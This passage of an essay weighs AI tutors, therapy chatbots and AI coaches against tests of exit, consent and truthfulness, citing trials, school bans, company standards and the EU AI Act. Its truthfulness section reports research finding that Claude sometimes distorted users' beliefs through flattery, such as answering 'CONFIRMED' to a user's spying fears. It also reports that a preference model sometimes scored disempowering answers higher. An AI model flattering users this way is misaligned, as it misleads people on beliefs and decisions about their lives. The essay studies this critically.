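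Good habits can also disappear when the tool is taken away. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) describes an interface that got students on a graduate robotics course to ask ChatGPT better questions, but the improvement didn't carry over when they returned to the ordinary version. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports more success with a mentoring programme for disadvantaged pupils. The programme's AI could not give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. It seemed to help pupils manage their own learning, though longer follow-up is still needed.

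*Who's in Charge?* counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Its example of a loss that doesn't matter is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS. Similarly, a woman can depend on a chatbot to format her invoices without being disempowered, but a pupil can't depend on one to do her algebra, because the lessons are meant to teach her to do it herself.

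Most AI tutors easily pass the exit test on whether pupils are free to stop using them, but do less well on whether pupils can manage without them. A school could check this second point by taking the tutor away every few weeks and seeing what its pupils can still do.

### Consent: children and clients

Adults decide whether children may use AI tutors, and in September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States decided against it for now. Education Week reported that New York City had banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for pupils of all ages.

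For younger children, these restrictions are easy to defend. Walker and colleagues found only five new studies of student tools in American schools, and in the large maths trial pupils in grades 6 to 8 gained nothing overall. Children of that age would probably lose little in maths from a pause. They may lose more in English, because sixth graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing programme, scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state test, though that study did not assign pupils to the programme at random.

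The case for keeping AI out of school is weaker for teenagers. A 16-year-old can understand that having a chatbot write her essays will leave her less able to write them herself, and she can use one at home whatever her school decides. A school that never lets her use AI also gives up the chance to teach her when not to use it.

Adults can consent for themselves, and therapy chatbots show when this works well. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to test a chatbot called Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used it, and that symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average among those with depression. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise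 in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the other participants were on a waiting list. If some of them were recovering too, the 51 per cent figure overstates Therabot's effect. Because the comparison group was a waiting list, the trial also can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

Someone who wants to be less depressed can judge the result by standards she already has. Users of Flourish, an AI well-being app, can largely do the same. In a six-week trial with 486 American undergraduates, the app made users more resilient and less lonely, but had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

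A life coach may change a person's standards, as therapy might lead the ambitious woman to care less about success. Human therapists can unintentionally draw patients towards the therapists' own values, and people in the Therabot trial said they could trust it about as much as a professional. The trial's main results cover symptoms and trust, so they don't show whether anyone's values changed.

Like a therapist's patient, a coach's client can still consent to the process, and an AI coach could make this easier by recording her original goals. Every few weeks it could show her the record, point out what has changed and ask whether she wants to continue. She might be glad to have dropped her old goals, or realise that she never decided to drop them.

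*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people want AI to influence them. It analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked in a survey how an AI should behave. About 18 per cent objected to AI influencing users or being biased, while only 12 people, under 1 per cent, wanted it to be influential. Many of those who objected wanted the AI to leave decisions to them.

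This finding doesn't show that people oppose AI tutors, since four-fifths of the respondents didn't mention influence, and the researchers put influence and political bias in the same category. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to change her politics may be delighted if it gets her to enjoy chemistry. Respondents also often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it may do on request. AI coaches should follow the same distinction and not try to change a person's values unless she has asked for help with them.

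By this standard, Therabot's patients consented adequately. An AI coach's client has consented only if the coach keeps asking for her consent. For a small child, the most anyone can offer is a decision by a parent or school that the child can question later.

### Truthfulness: flattery and borrowed judgement

A tutor fails the truthfulness test if it tells a pupil she is doing brilliantly when she isn't, and she may not notice. In the Turkish trial, students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learnt, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A chatbot can have this effect even without praising students, because they can mistake a page of correct answers for progress.

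Flattery is a more serious problem in conversations about people's lives. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. The model looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Example |
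|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms that a user is the victim of a conspiracy |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions across her life |

Mild cases were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Potential distortion of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are topics an AI coach would cover.

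These rates measure risk, not harm. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and found no clear case of a distorted value judgement. This is only mildly reassuring, because a user who regrets a message may return and say so, but one who has adopted the AI's values has no reason to complain. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

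Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly through flattery, agreeing too warmly with what they already thought, and rarely invented a falsehood. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to a user who believed that colleagues were spying on him. Users usually invited this by asking whether they were right, whether a partner was toxic or what to write to an ex, and they accepted the answer with little argument.

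Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than usual. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's words or moral judgements, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. The sample includes only users who chose to leave feedback, but it still supports the worry that approval can come from the same process that misled the person.

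A coach that asks empathetic questions may be more helpful than an agreeable one. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which 134 university students discussed their social dilemmas with AI companions, or wrote in a journal, every day for two weeks. An affirming companion improved students' good moods the most, but one that asked empathetic questions reduced their bad moods more and improved the widest range of social and emotional skills.

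AI coaches therefore pass the truthfulness test in the great majority of conversations, but they fail it most often when users most want to be told they are right.

### What companies and the law require

Several written standards now deal with this kind of influence. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, a user's reliance on the model is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Claude can just write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, it should help her do that. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to flatter users or encourage emotional dependence.

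The constitution's standard works well for the fraction experiments. An adult doing sums for a few dollars would probably endorse asking for the answers, while a pupil with an exam in June would not. It works less well for the man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him, because he might reflect for an hour and still be grateful to the chatbot. "On reflection" has to include thinking that the chatbot hasn't already shaped, perhaps with a friend who disagrees. These documents also describe what companies intend, which doesn't show how a model behaves.

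The European Union's AI Act is binding but narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to its preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment that a patient has explicitly consented to.

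The exception suits something like Therabot, whose patients know what they want from it. It's unclear whether the exception would cover an app selling life coaching, which usually isn't medical treatment. The ban probably wouldn't apply to the Turkish chatbot either, because giving students the answers they ask for isn't deceptive, and a court might not regard a worse exam result as significant harm.

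### Paying for attention or for independence

An AI tutor's behaviour also depends on what its maker gets paid for. Suppose Maya has 20 maths problems a week for 30 weeks. If the tutor gives her the answers, each problem takes two minutes and she never learns to do them herself, so she uses it for 20 × 2 × 30 = 1,200 minutes. If it teaches her, each problem takes six minutes but she can work alone after five weeks, for a total of 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 minutes. A company paid by the minute therefore earns twice as much by giving her the answers, while one whose pay depends on an exam she takes without the tutor does better by teaching her.

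Engagement and teaching don't always conflict. If Maya enjoyed being able to do the first topic and came back for harder ones, she might spend more time with the teaching tutor as well. But the evidence gives a company little reason to count on this. The English pupils preferred the chatbot that taught them least, and Claude's users gave high ratings to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* also reports that a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering ones higher. Heinz and colleagues similarly note that companion chatbots can be highly engaging although nobody has trained or tested them to treat illness.

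Judging tutors by pupils' later independence also has drawbacks. A company could recruit pupils who would have done well anyway, or drill its pupils for the exam, which has been a problem for as long as exams have existed. A school could address the recruitment problem by drawing lots for places and comparing the pupils who got one with those who didn't.

Even an honest exam would not show whether Maya has come to like maths. As in the formal example of the music tutor, how worthwhile the lessons seem to the pupil depends on whether she is asked before or after they change her. A school could record whether Maya joins the maths club or borrows a puzzle book without a teacher asking her to. But if the software company's pay depended on those records, it would be making money by creating a want, as Tom's streaming service was. A piano teacher also hopes her pupils will keep playing, and few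 parents object, because she is open about it and they can stop the lessons. Maya's parents could accept the same aim from the company if it told them what it was paid for and Maya could give up the maths club without losing her tutor.
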